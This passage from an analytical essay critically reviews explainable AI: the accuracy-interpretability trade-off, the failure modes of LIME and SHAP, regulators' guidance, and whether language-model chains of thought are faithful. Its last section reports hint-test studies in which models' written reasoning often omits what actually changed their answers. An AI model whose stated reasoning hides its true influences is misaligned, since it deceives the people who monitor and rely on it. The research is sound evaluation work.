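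### A test with teachers and estate agents

Most of this dispute is about the vertical axis of DARPA's chart. In the 2022 paper *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested both axes. They imagined a government use for each of two public datasets. In one, a school that can tutor a quarter of its students wants to find those likely to fail. In the other, a tax office that can inspect a quarter of houses wants to find those worth at least $645,000. The researchers trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of readable model on each dataset. Besides accuracy, they measured precision in the top quarter, which is roughly the share of correct picks among the quarter of cases the model ranks highest.

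| | Best black box | Best readable model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Whether there is a trade-off for houses depends on the measure. The readable model is one point behind in accuracy, but a tax office that can visit only a quarter of the houses cares about the last row, where the gap is seven points. Two of the features in the student data included information from the year the models were predicting. This flaw made the task easier for every model and may have narrowed the differences between them.

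To measure interpretability, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who work in schools and 168 who work in real estate. Each person saw one black box and one readable model. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP explanations, and the readable model was a decision tree or a linear regression, shown as a diagram or a formula. Participants were asked to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and to name the model's most important feature.

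On average, people did about equally well with both kinds of model, with no statistically significant difference on either task. Decision trees, at the explainable end of DARPA's chart, gave the worst results on the second task, because many people picked the feature at the top of the diagram whether or not it mattered most. Some participants also found that task confusing because they saw a single case but had to answer about the whole model. The paper is inconsistent about a third measure, how confusing people found the models. Its results section reports that the readable models were significantly more confusing, but its discussion reports no significant difference.

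Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box can be both the most accurate and the most explainable model, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The black box that led by seven points on the housing data was XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, and no participant saw it. Participants saw the random forest, whose precision of 0.78 was the same as the decision tree's. The study also measured only whether people could tell what a model would do. A clerk may correctly predict a refusal without knowing that the postcode caused it, so the study doesn't address Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations.

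Other researchers have questioned the horizontal axis. *Research paper published in IJIM*, a news item from the German university OVGU, summarises a study that found three loose groups of algorithms rather than a continuous scale, and advises people to stop ranking algorithms by explainability.

### Newer tests on tables

The evidence on tabular data has grown a good deal since Rudin's paper. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets and found "no strict trade-off". An additive model computes

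score = *b* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + …

where each *g* is a curve for one input that a person can plot and inspect.

A larger comparison is less favourable to readable models. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) tested many methods on four collections of datasets. The four methods in the table are logistic regression, the additive model EBM, the boosted trees of CatBoost, and TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. Such a model is a large pretrained network that reads the labelled rows of a new dataset and predicts the labels of the other rows without further training.

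| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

EBM is never more than two points behind CatBoost and is level with it on two collections, so Rudin's claim holds up fairly well for additive models against the black boxes of 2019. EBM trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and logistic regression trails it by 5.9 to 10.8. But Eisenberg and colleagues gave each method at most 1,600 training rows, so the gaps may differ on larger tables. They also kept the datasets fixed, so nobody read the models and repaired the data, the step that Rudin says makes the difference.

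Averages can obscure how much the accuracy gap between readable and more complex models varies by dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. Logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716 on one dataset, but they scored 0.358 and 0.974 on another. A decision tree reached 0.932 on that second dataset, so a team that tried only logistic regression would have badly overestimated how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable model. A likely reason for such differences, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting in combination.

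It is also hard for a team to tell beforehand which readable model to use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, they found no stable ranking and could not tell from a dataset's properties which method would perform best. The methods that search for the shortest models also took much longer to train, which fits Crook and colleagues' point about time.

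Some researchers now try to make the foundation models themselves readable. The method that Eisenberg and colleagues propose uses a foundation model to find past cases similar to a new one, then fits a linear formula for the new case. On average, it is only 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2. A person can read the formula but can't see why the foundation model considered those cases similar. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a method that shows how much weight each past case received, and reports 82.9% accuracy against 83.3% for the original model on 55 datasets. When Eisenberg and colleagues compared this second method with a newer foundation model on more datasets, the gap was at least 2.4 points. Both methods are interpretable in a weaker sense than a list of three rules is.

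### Images and language

Rudin's paper includes one example with photographs, a network her colleagues built that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training pictures. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network they started from. The network still learns what counts as similar, so a person can see which parts it compares but not everything that makes them count as similar. Rudin calls this interpretable because she wants each field to define the word for itself. That is reasonable, but it makes her claim hard to refute, since a looser definition lets more models count as interpretable.

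Language models support Crook and colleagues' position much more clearly. Nobody has a decision tree or an additive model that can summarise a contract or answer a patient's question as well as a large language model. The results on tables don't cover such tasks, and a rule that banned opaque models wherever a readable one performs equally well would not ban language models for them. The rule could still apply to a bank that feeds applicants' incomes and debts into a language model and asks whom to refuse, because that information fits in a table.

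### How writers on policy state the trade-off

Policy documents that state the trade-off seldom keep these distinctions. In *The Tensions Between Explainable AI and Good Public Policy*, an article for the US think tank Brookings, Coyle (2020) writes that "there is often a trade-off" between performance and explainability in machine learning, particularly deep learning. The "often" is fair, but her subjects include bail, sentencing and welfare claims, where the data usually come in tables. Rudin reports that, on data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors. COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so it is opaque because of commercial secrecy, not because accuracy requires it.

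An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review goes further, describing the trade-off as a necessity that "flows out of the intrinsic characteristics of different machine learning models". Its example is again a risk score, built from facts such as past behaviour and family history. Rudin disputes that the trade-off is necessary for problems much like this one.

Official texts tend to be more careful. In its *Four Principles*, NIST cites Rudin and leaves open whether accuracy must be traded for interpretability, though it was less careful in its later risk framework. In 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, said they could accept less explainability for better performance if banks manage the risks. Academic writers can be blunter. Hammann and Wouters (2025) tell accounting researchers that there is "generally a trade-off".

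Claims against the trade-off also become stronger when they are cited. Bell and colleagues wrote that they had not *observed* a direct trade-off in two datasets, but a review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), reports that they *demonstrated* there was none. Billa and colleagues cite Kruschel and colleagues' comparison of additive models as "strong evidence against the presumed trade-off", but omit that its conclusion was limited to tabular data and ruled out only a strict trade-off. An official who relied on either summary could require a readable model for a task that no readable model can do.

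The opposite mistake, assuming that good predictions require a black box, is probably more common. The organisers of the FICO competition made it when they told entrants to build a black box for credit predictions and then explain it. A regulator who makes the same assumption will ask lenders for post-hoc explanations and never ask whether they tried a readable model. The applicant then gets an explanation that may be unfaithful, even though a model that needed no separate explanation might have predicted just as well.

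Rudin's weaker proposal, that organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task, would replace the assumed trade-off with a measurement. A company could satisfy a vague version of the rule by training one poor logistic regression, so the rule should require several kinds of readable model and a fair effort on each. It should also specify the measure that matters for the decision. In the housing example, the report would have shown the tax office a gap of one point if it measured accuracy, but seven if it measured results on the houses the office would inspect.

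## Feature attributions: test results and official guidance

A lender that keeps using a black-box model still has to explain why it refuses applicants, and LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for this. Both methods give each input a score, but the scores measure different things. Each method can also give several answers about the same decision, depending on settings that the applicant never sees.

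### How LIME fits a simpler model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain one decision, the program goes through five steps:

1. It makes many variations of the case. For a loan applicant it changes income or debts at random, for a text it deletes words, and for a picture it greys out patches.
2. It runs every variation through the black box and records the score.
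3. It gives each variation a weight, which is larger the closer the variation is to the original case.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a linear one with only a few inputs, to the weighted scores.
5. It reports the coefficients of that formula as the explanation.

Write *s(z)* for the black box's score on a variation *z*, *g(z)* for the simple formula's score and π(*z*) for the weight. LIME looks for the formula *g* that makes

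Σ π(*z*) × (*s(z)* − *g(z)*)² + a penalty for complexity

as small as possible.

Someone has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and that choice can reverse the explanation. Suppose a motor insurer's risk score falls by one point for each year of a driver's age until 50, then rises by three points a year. The driver is 45. If LIME fits a line to drivers within five years of her age, the best fit gives age a coefficient of −1, so getting older seems to lower her risk. If it fits a line to drivers within twenty years of her age, all weighted equally, the best fit gives a coefficient of about +0.27, so getting older seems to raise her risk.

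### How SHAP divides a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

Imagine revealing the facts about an applicant one at a time and noting how far the expected score moves each time. The size of each move depends on the order, so SHAP takes the average over all possible orders. For input *i*, the result is

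φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the facts in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

The credit notice that Shanklin and colleagues criticised relied on this averaging. A short credit history and heavy use of credit raised the risk score by 4, but only when both were present. The method assigns the whole 4 to whichever factor comes second in the order. Each comes second half the time, so each gets an average of 2.

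The number of groups doubles with every extra input, so the FICO loan data, which have 23 inputs, have about 8.4 million groups. Most programs estimate the values from a sample of groups or use shortcuts that work for one type of model, such as decision trees.

### One decision, two sets of reasons

The formula doesn't define the "expected score" when some facts are missing, and two definitions are standard. The *conditional* version averages the score over people who share the known facts. The *interventional* version keeps the known facts and fills in the others from people picked at random, even if nobody has the resulting combination.

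As an example, a model scores applicants at 2 × income and does not use postcode. Income and postcode are each +1 or −1, equally often, and they always match because everyone with a high income lives in one area and everyone with a low income lives in the other. An applicant with +1 for both scores 2, and the average score is 0.

| Facts known | Expected score, conditional | Expected score, interventional |
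|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 2 | 2 |
| Postcode only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The versions differ only in the third row. In the conditional version, knowing her postcode is as good as knowing her income. Whichever fact comes first moves the score from 0 to 2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1. In the interventional version, her postcode doesn't change the score in either order, so income gets 2 and postcode gets 0. Using SHAP, the bank could tell her either that her postcode accounted for half of her score or that it played no part.

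For this applicant, the interventional answer is the faithful one, because moving house would not change her score. But to compute it, the program has to run the model on nonexistent people who have a low income and a high-income postcode. A real model's training data would contain no such cases, so the model may score them strangely.

The conditional version avoids impossible applicants, but it cannot tell certain models apart. Suppose two other banks use income + postcode and 2 × postcode. All three banks' formulas give every real applicant the same score, and conditional SHAP assigns 1 to income and 1 to postcode for each formula. Interventional SHAP assigns them 2 and 0 for the first bank, 1 and 1 for the second, and 0 and 2 for the third. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the versions depends on the purpose.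 An investigator may prefer the conditional version to find out whether postcode carries information about income, while an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs the interventional version.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and then, to make the calculation practical, assumed that the inputs are independent of one another. That assumption produces the interventional version of SHAP. A bank that cites their definition but runs software based on their approximation may therefore be describing one version and using the other.

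### Saliency maps of networks that have forgotten everything

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs, with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original, both by eye and with similarity measures.

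In a second test they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled as a shoe. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map looks the same for such a network as for a properly trained one, it cannot show what the trained network has learned about shirts.

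Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. These maps trace the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge-detecting filter does without any training. A person who sees a neatly outlined bird easily assumes that the network recognised that outline.

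Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, so their result is no evidence against either. Their test can expose some bad methods, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is good. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that maps with no useful information can score well, because noise also changes when the weights do. They also found that some of a network's internal pattern survives the randomisation, so even a good map shouldn't change completely.

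### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods contradict each other about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets of tables, text and images.

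The researchers measured disagreement in six ways. The simplest counts how many features appear on both methods' lists of the most important ones. If LIME picks income, debts and age while SHAP picks income, debts and postcode, they agree on two out of three. Stricter measures also require the features to be in the same order, or to push the score in the same direction. The methods often disagreed, and how much they disagreed depended on the data and on which two methods were compared.

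In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants commonly chose a method because they thought its theory was better or because it was newer, or they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. In the example of the woman refused because of her postcode, an analyst with two conflicting outputs would probably keep the one that gave "short credit history" as the reason.

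LIME and SHAP can both be correct when they disagree, because they answer different questions, as the insurer and the bank above show. But a refusal notice has room for only one list, and a bank can't choose between the two by running a standard faithfulness test. Shanklin and colleagues proved in 2026 that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### What an attribution cannot establish

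The most general result is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each input, the method scores each input by that input's own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

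A model with a single input shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose a bank scores applicants only on their debts, and an applicant scores 70 when the average is 50. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so her debts get +20. In one model, paying off a little debt would raise her score. In another, it would lower her score, but she still scores 70 and the average is still 50 because the models also differ at other levels of debt. The attribution is +20 in both cases, so she can't use it to tell whether paying off a little debt would help.

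Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider rules that turn attributions into a yes-or-no answer about how a model behaves near a case. If the possible models are flexible enough, any such rule's worst-case rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem covers questions such as whether a small change would help an applicant and whether the model is sensitive to a feature it ought to ignore.

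The theorem applies to models as flexible as neural networks, but not to a short linear formula, for which SHAP values combined with the applicant's data do reveal the slope. It also doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, whose scores need not add up in the required way. It shows that complete and linear methods can fail to beat guessing, not that they always do, so citing it as proof that SHAP is useless would overstate its scope. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. Answering the applicant's question this way means running the model twice, once with her actual debts and once with slightly lower debts.

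More recent work has found failures that aren't caused by estimation or by correlated inputs. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) starts from cases in which exactly calculated SHAP values are misleading about which inputs matter. Such cases can be very small. Suppose an office's model gives priority level 1 to everyone with a doctor's referral. People without a referral get level 0 if they have a job and level 4 if they don't. The four combinations of referral and job status are equally common, so the average level is 1.5.

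A claimant with a referral and a job gets level 1. The referral alone determines the level, so her job makes no difference. But if the referral is revealed first, the expected level falls from 1.5 to 1, and if it is revealed after the job, the level rises from 0.5 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, which cancel out, so it gives the referral 0, while it gives the job −0.5. Létoffé and colleagues propose a change to what SHAP averages that removes the known failures of this kind, so their paper supports repairing SHAP rather than dropping it.

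Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tests of nine methods showed that the problems are not confined to SHAP. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) warns that unfaithful, irrelevant or incoherent explanations can themselves create substantial risks. A developer with something to hide can also manipulate attributions.

### The case for using them anyway

Attributions can still be useful to people who build models. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

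This is a good result for LIME, although the researchers had planted one obvious flaw and picked the examples. The explanation only had to be accurate enough to make the students suspect the background, and a developer could then confirm the suspicion by testing the model on a photo of a husky in snow.

Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, defends explanation techniques in similar terms, as ways to improve a person's mental picture of a black box. He compares them with charts, which leave out most of the data but are still useful when they suit the purpose. Chung and colleagues are much more critical of explainable AI but make the related point that only the full model, with all its weights, describes the complete mechanism. An explanation that left nothing out could replace the model, so a useful summary of a large network has to be incomplete.

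Sankaran also retells a well-known case from medicine. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could send the others home. When they examined the importance of its features, they found that it rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. Relying on the model would have put asthma patients at risk, and the researchers could remove the association before anyone did. The case shows the value of examining how a model makes predictions, but the researchers could fix this one because people could read and edit it. With a black box, an attribution might have revealed the problem but would not have identified a rule to delete.

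Feature attributions are also less dependable as a warning that a model relies on the wrong features when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on artificial flaws in pictures, then checked whether explanations would reveal a flaw to somebody who had not been told about it. The methods did poorly, especially with flaws that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A blur is harder to spot in a heat map than snow because it is spread over the whole picture. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a flaw when the model was not relying on it.

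So the defence holds best for a developer who has the model, can test a lead, and loses little time if it is false. A refused applicant has only the notice and can't rerun the model. The company that chose the explanation may also prefer her not to contest the decision, a conflict of interests that Bordt and colleagues (2022) call an adversarial context. Official guidance should therefore specify whether it covers explanations used by developers to test a model or those given to people affected by its decisions.

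### The British guidance

The Alan Turing Institute and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* for organisations that must explain decisions to the people affected. The guidance dates from 2020, so they could have known about the 2018 saliency tests but not about the later results on disagreement or the impossibility theorem. It has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025.

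The ICO's guidance was cautious from the start. *Task 3*, the chapter for people who build systems, advises organisations to prefer readable models for data about people's behaviour and social characteristics. It says that tools that explain black boxes are often "imperfect approximations" and that relying on them too much may mislead. It describes fidelity, a term close in meaning to faithfulness, as a suitable main goal. A checklist asks organisations to recognise that the tools won't give a full picture, and to tell staff and the people affected about this limitation. It also asks whether they have tested that a tool such as LIME or SHAP will inform people rather than mislead them.

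The ICO's *Annexe 3* gives the details in a table, with one column for what each method does and another for its limitations. It warns that nobody has settled how to define the neighbourhood in LIME and that small changes to it can produce very different explanations, as with the insurer's two answers about age. It adds that tiny changes to the black box can make LIME unreliable, which casts doubt on the assumption that a simple model can always imitate a complicated one near a given case.

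Their account of SHAP is less reliable. They write that SHAP can "axiomatically guarantee the consistency and accuracy" of its estimate of a feature's effect. Lundberg and Lee do prove a property called "local accuracy", but it means only that the values add up to the model's output. The British text treats this as a general guarantee of accuracy. In the postcode example, the values 1 and 1 add up to 2, as do 2 and 0, so both answers have local accuracy even though only one is right about the model.

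The same table describes only the interventional version of SHAP, in which random stand-ins replace the missing facts. The authors rightly list as a limitation that this ignores connections between the inputs. They then mention efforts to account for those connections, as if this would simply improve SHAP, but it can also change which question SHAP answers. In the postcode example, it would move the result from 2 and 0 towards 1 and 1, giving credit to an input that the model ignores.

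A similar problem affects the advice on surrogate models, the broader family to which LIME belongs. The advice is to use a statistic called R² as a good measure of how accurately the simple model approximates the original. But R² compares only the models' outputs, so a surrogate that calculated scores as 2 × postcode would match the bank's 2 × income for every real applicant and reach a perfect R² of 1, while wrongly attributing every score to postcode instead of income.

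The ICO's reading list, *Annexe 4*, gives little help to readers who want to follow up the warnings. Its entries for LIME and SHAP list only the inventors' papers, their software and Shapley's 1953 article. Rudin's *Stop Explaining* appears only under the resources on types of algorithm, and the 2018 saliency tests are missing. The ICO does caution that methods producing heat maps reveal very little of a network's reasoning, but a reader would not learn that some maps look nearly the same after most of what the network learned has been erased.

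The warnings also become weaker in other parts of the guidance. According to the checklist in the chapter for builders, explanations should be "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable". A later passage in the same chapter, on communicating results, omits accuracy and calls for "plausible and easily understandable accounts". The ICO's *Policies and procedures*, which covers what an organisation should put into its internal rules, names LIME as an example of a tool for extracting the reasons for a decision, without any warning. A manager who drafts the rules from that page alone may well include LIME and leave out the test.

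Even so, the guidance covers most of the limits known in 2020. Under the guidance, organisations should check that a tool is reliable, but it doesn't specify a test or a level of performance the tool must reach. A bank could therefore consider the check complete after looking at a few explanations that seemed sensible.

### The international specification

ISO/IEC published the final version of its specification TS 6254 in September 2025. The catalogue of methods, which includes sections on local and global post-hoc methods, takes up about 25 pages, and a separate annex on concerns and limitations takes up four.

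In the ISO/IEC draft of March 2025, the annex's headings are mostly about people. They include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, explanations that are too persuasive, security, privacy and information overload. No heading covers explanations that are unfaithful to the model or methods that contradict each other. The listed problems are real, and the data scientists who trusted their intuition had one of them. But an organisation that worked through the list could train its staff to read attributions carefully without ever checking whether the attributions were correct.

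The draft's definitions don't fill the gap. ISO/IEC define "behavioural accuracy" as a match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system makes. This definition has the same problem as R². "High-income postcode, high score" leads to the right outcome for every applicant of the imaginary bank, so it has perfect behavioural accuracy. Since ISO/IEC also allow an explanation to be a "justification", which need not identify what affected the decision, the bank could give this explanation and meet both definitions. To their credit, ISO/IEC do include about two pages on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations.

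Access to the specification is a further obstacle because it costs 204 Swiss francs. The introduction, scope and table of contents are free, but the annex on limitations and the bibliography are in the paid part. Officials who read only the free pages will find the statement that organisations can use the methods to comply, but not the reservations or the studies behind them.

### The European guidance

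The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In its November 2025 guidance on managing AI risks, the EDPS (2025) treats interpretability and explainability as prerequisites for complying with data protection law. It presents them as ways for an institution to make sure its system works as expected and that staff can readily identify errors and biases.

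The EDPS gives the example of a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. It overstates what LIME does when it says that LIME can produce a heat map showing "which parts of the X-ray the model focused on to make its decision", and that this helps radiologists understand the model's reasoning. LIME greys out patches of the X-ray, records the network's scores and fits a linear formula to them. The map shows which patches had large coefficients in that formula. Dividing the X-ray differently, or changing how LIME weights the altered images by their similarity to the original, could produce a different map. The altered images are also unlike the network's training images, because they have grey holes. If the map highlights part of the left lung, a radiologist can't tell from it whether the network responded to fluid, a rib or a mark left by the scanner.

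The EDPS lists considering "techniques for explainability such as LIME or SHAP" among its measures against unexplainable systems. It cites the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues for LIME and the one by Lundberg and Lee for SHAP, but in these passages it cites no independent test and gives no limitations of either method. It says institutions should document the limitations of their AI system, but doesn't ask them to do the same for the explanations. The 2018 saliency tests, the study of disagreement, the impossibility theorem and the British warnings of 2020 were all available by late 2025. The EDPS even cites a page from the ICO's guidance in the next item on its list, but not the pages with the warnings.

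The EDPS also knew of the problem. In a November 2023 presentation on explainable AI, it followed a slide about LIME with one headed "Post hoc explanations: not a silver bullet" (EDPS, 2023). Two years later, the EDPS still included LIME but no longer put the warning beside it.

A few pages later, the EDPS gives COMPAS as an example of biased design. It writes that COMPAS was biased against African American defendants partly because "the model wrongly assumed a linear relationship" between some features and the prediction. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), which the EDPS cites for this, argues that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, as Rudin also argued to NIST. The EDPS attributes to COMPAS a mistaken assumption that the paper found in the journalists' linear imitation of it. The paper's warning that a simple imitation can misrepresent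 a complicated model would have been a good reason to add a caution to the passage on LIME, which also imitates a complicated model with a linear one.

### A call to challenge post-hoc explanations

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) urge officials to accept post-hoc explanations less readily in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They complain that policy texts rarely distinguish models that people can read from separate methods that estimate what a black box is doing. They call such estimates "guestimates" and propose "no-go" zones, high-impact uses where post-hoc explanations would be unacceptable.

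Their central complaint is fair, and the following year's European guidance is a good example of what they object to. But they overstate some of the evidence. They write that with slightly different data or models, post-hoc explanations are "likely to be completely different", and give no measurements to support this. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement varied with the data and the methods. In a table, Witzel and colleagues put "no" for both the completeness and the soundness of LIME and SHAP, without a test to support these ratings. They also list SHAP as a global method, the mistake that NIST corrected between its draft and its final report.

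They also warn that SHAP splits credit among correlated inputs, so the most important one may look minor. The postcode example shows that this depends on the version of SHAP. Conditional SHAP splits the credit even when the model uses only one of the inputs, while interventional SHAP splits it only when the model uses several, in which case the small scores are accurate.

The three have an interest in promoting Fiins, the technique they present as the solution, because they are the chief executive, chief data scientist and chief technology officer of PolyML, the company behind it. Fiins searches the data for a small set of inputs, typically three to seven, before anyone builds the production model. They claim that the resulting model is interpretable whatever algorithm a company uses, and conclude that "the capability to always construct an interpretable model does exist today". In their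 table, they give Fiins the best marks for clarity, simplicity and soundness.

Choosing fewer inputs makes a model easier to understand, but a neural network with five inputs can still combine them in ways nobody can follow. A refused applicant would know which five facts the bank looked at, but not which of them counted against her. She would learn more from Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals. A company's own case study also doesn't show that a readable model is always possible, which is a stronger claim than Rudin makes with her comparisons.

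The proposal for no-go zones doesn't depend on Fiins, so officials can consider it separately. When a decision about a person rests on a table of facts, additive models often perform nearly as well as the best black boxes, so a ban on relying on post-hoc explanations might reduce accuracy only slightly. For X-rays, a ban could reduce accuracy a great deal, and a regulator may do better to set conditions. It could require a hospital or lender that uses an attribution to name the method and its settings, including the version of SHAP. It could also require them to check each stated reason by changing that input in the model, alone and together with the others, to see whether the decision changes. In the example of the imaginary bank, this check would have immediately ruled out postcode as a reason.

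## Chains of thought as explanations

A bank that puts an applicant's details into a large language model does not seem to need a separate tool such as LIME or SHAP, because the model writes out its own reasons. Its chain of thought might cover the applicant's income, debts and two-year credit history before the model recommends a refusal. Anyone can follow this text, and it comes from the same model that made the recommendation.

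### Why the text may not match the computation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) describes how a model typically works out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes down Pythagoras' theorem, finds that the third side is 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. A reader can check every step, but this shows only that the argument is sound, because the model could have remembered the answer and written the same text.

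Language models compute each word in many components at once. Barez and colleagues argue that a single line of argument can describe at most one of several routes to an answer. They cite an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do. (The model wrote this description after answering, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning written beforehand.)

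Mistakes in the text are more direct evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues documented cases in which a model makes an error in its written steps and then continues as if it hadn't. For example, it may write that a triangle's third side is 16 cm, then use 13 cm when adding up the three sides. The final answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps, so the model must have done part of the work outside them.

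Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly than Jacovi and Goldberg do, because they also require the reasoning to be sound by standards that include the law. If the bank's model wrote "bad postcode, so refuse" and refused for that reason, the text would be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense and very useful to an investigator, but it would probably fail Barez and colleagues' definition.

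### The hint test

Researchers can test a chain of thought by supplying a reason themselves and seeing whether the model mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record its reasoning and its answer, say A.
2. They add a hint that favours a different option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
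3. They run the model again. If it does not switch to C, they set the question aside.
4. If it does switch, they check whether the new reasoning mentions the hint. They count the reasoning as faithful if it does and unfaithful if it doesn't.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned in their reasoning what had influenced their answers. In one experiment, the prompt included example multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position for a new question, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

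Barez and colleagues report the main number from Turpin and colleagues' study in two ways. In their introduction, they write that the models chose different answers in up to 36% of cases. Later, they write that the models' accuracy fell by up to 36%. These are different measurements, because a model can swap one wrong answer for another without becoming less accurate. The accuracy version, which they give twice, fits the experiment better, since Turpin and colleagues were steering the models towards wrong answers.

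Researchers then turned to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chua and Evans (2025) compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same company. Barez and colleagues give these rates:

| Model | Tested by | Reasoning mentions the hint |
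|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | about 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | about 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3, not a reasoning model | Chua and Evans | 7% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice with very different results, so a rate depends on the hints and questions the researchers chose as well as on the model. The rates also cover only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer, so the claim that Claude's reasoning is faithful a quarter of the time is broader than the finding.

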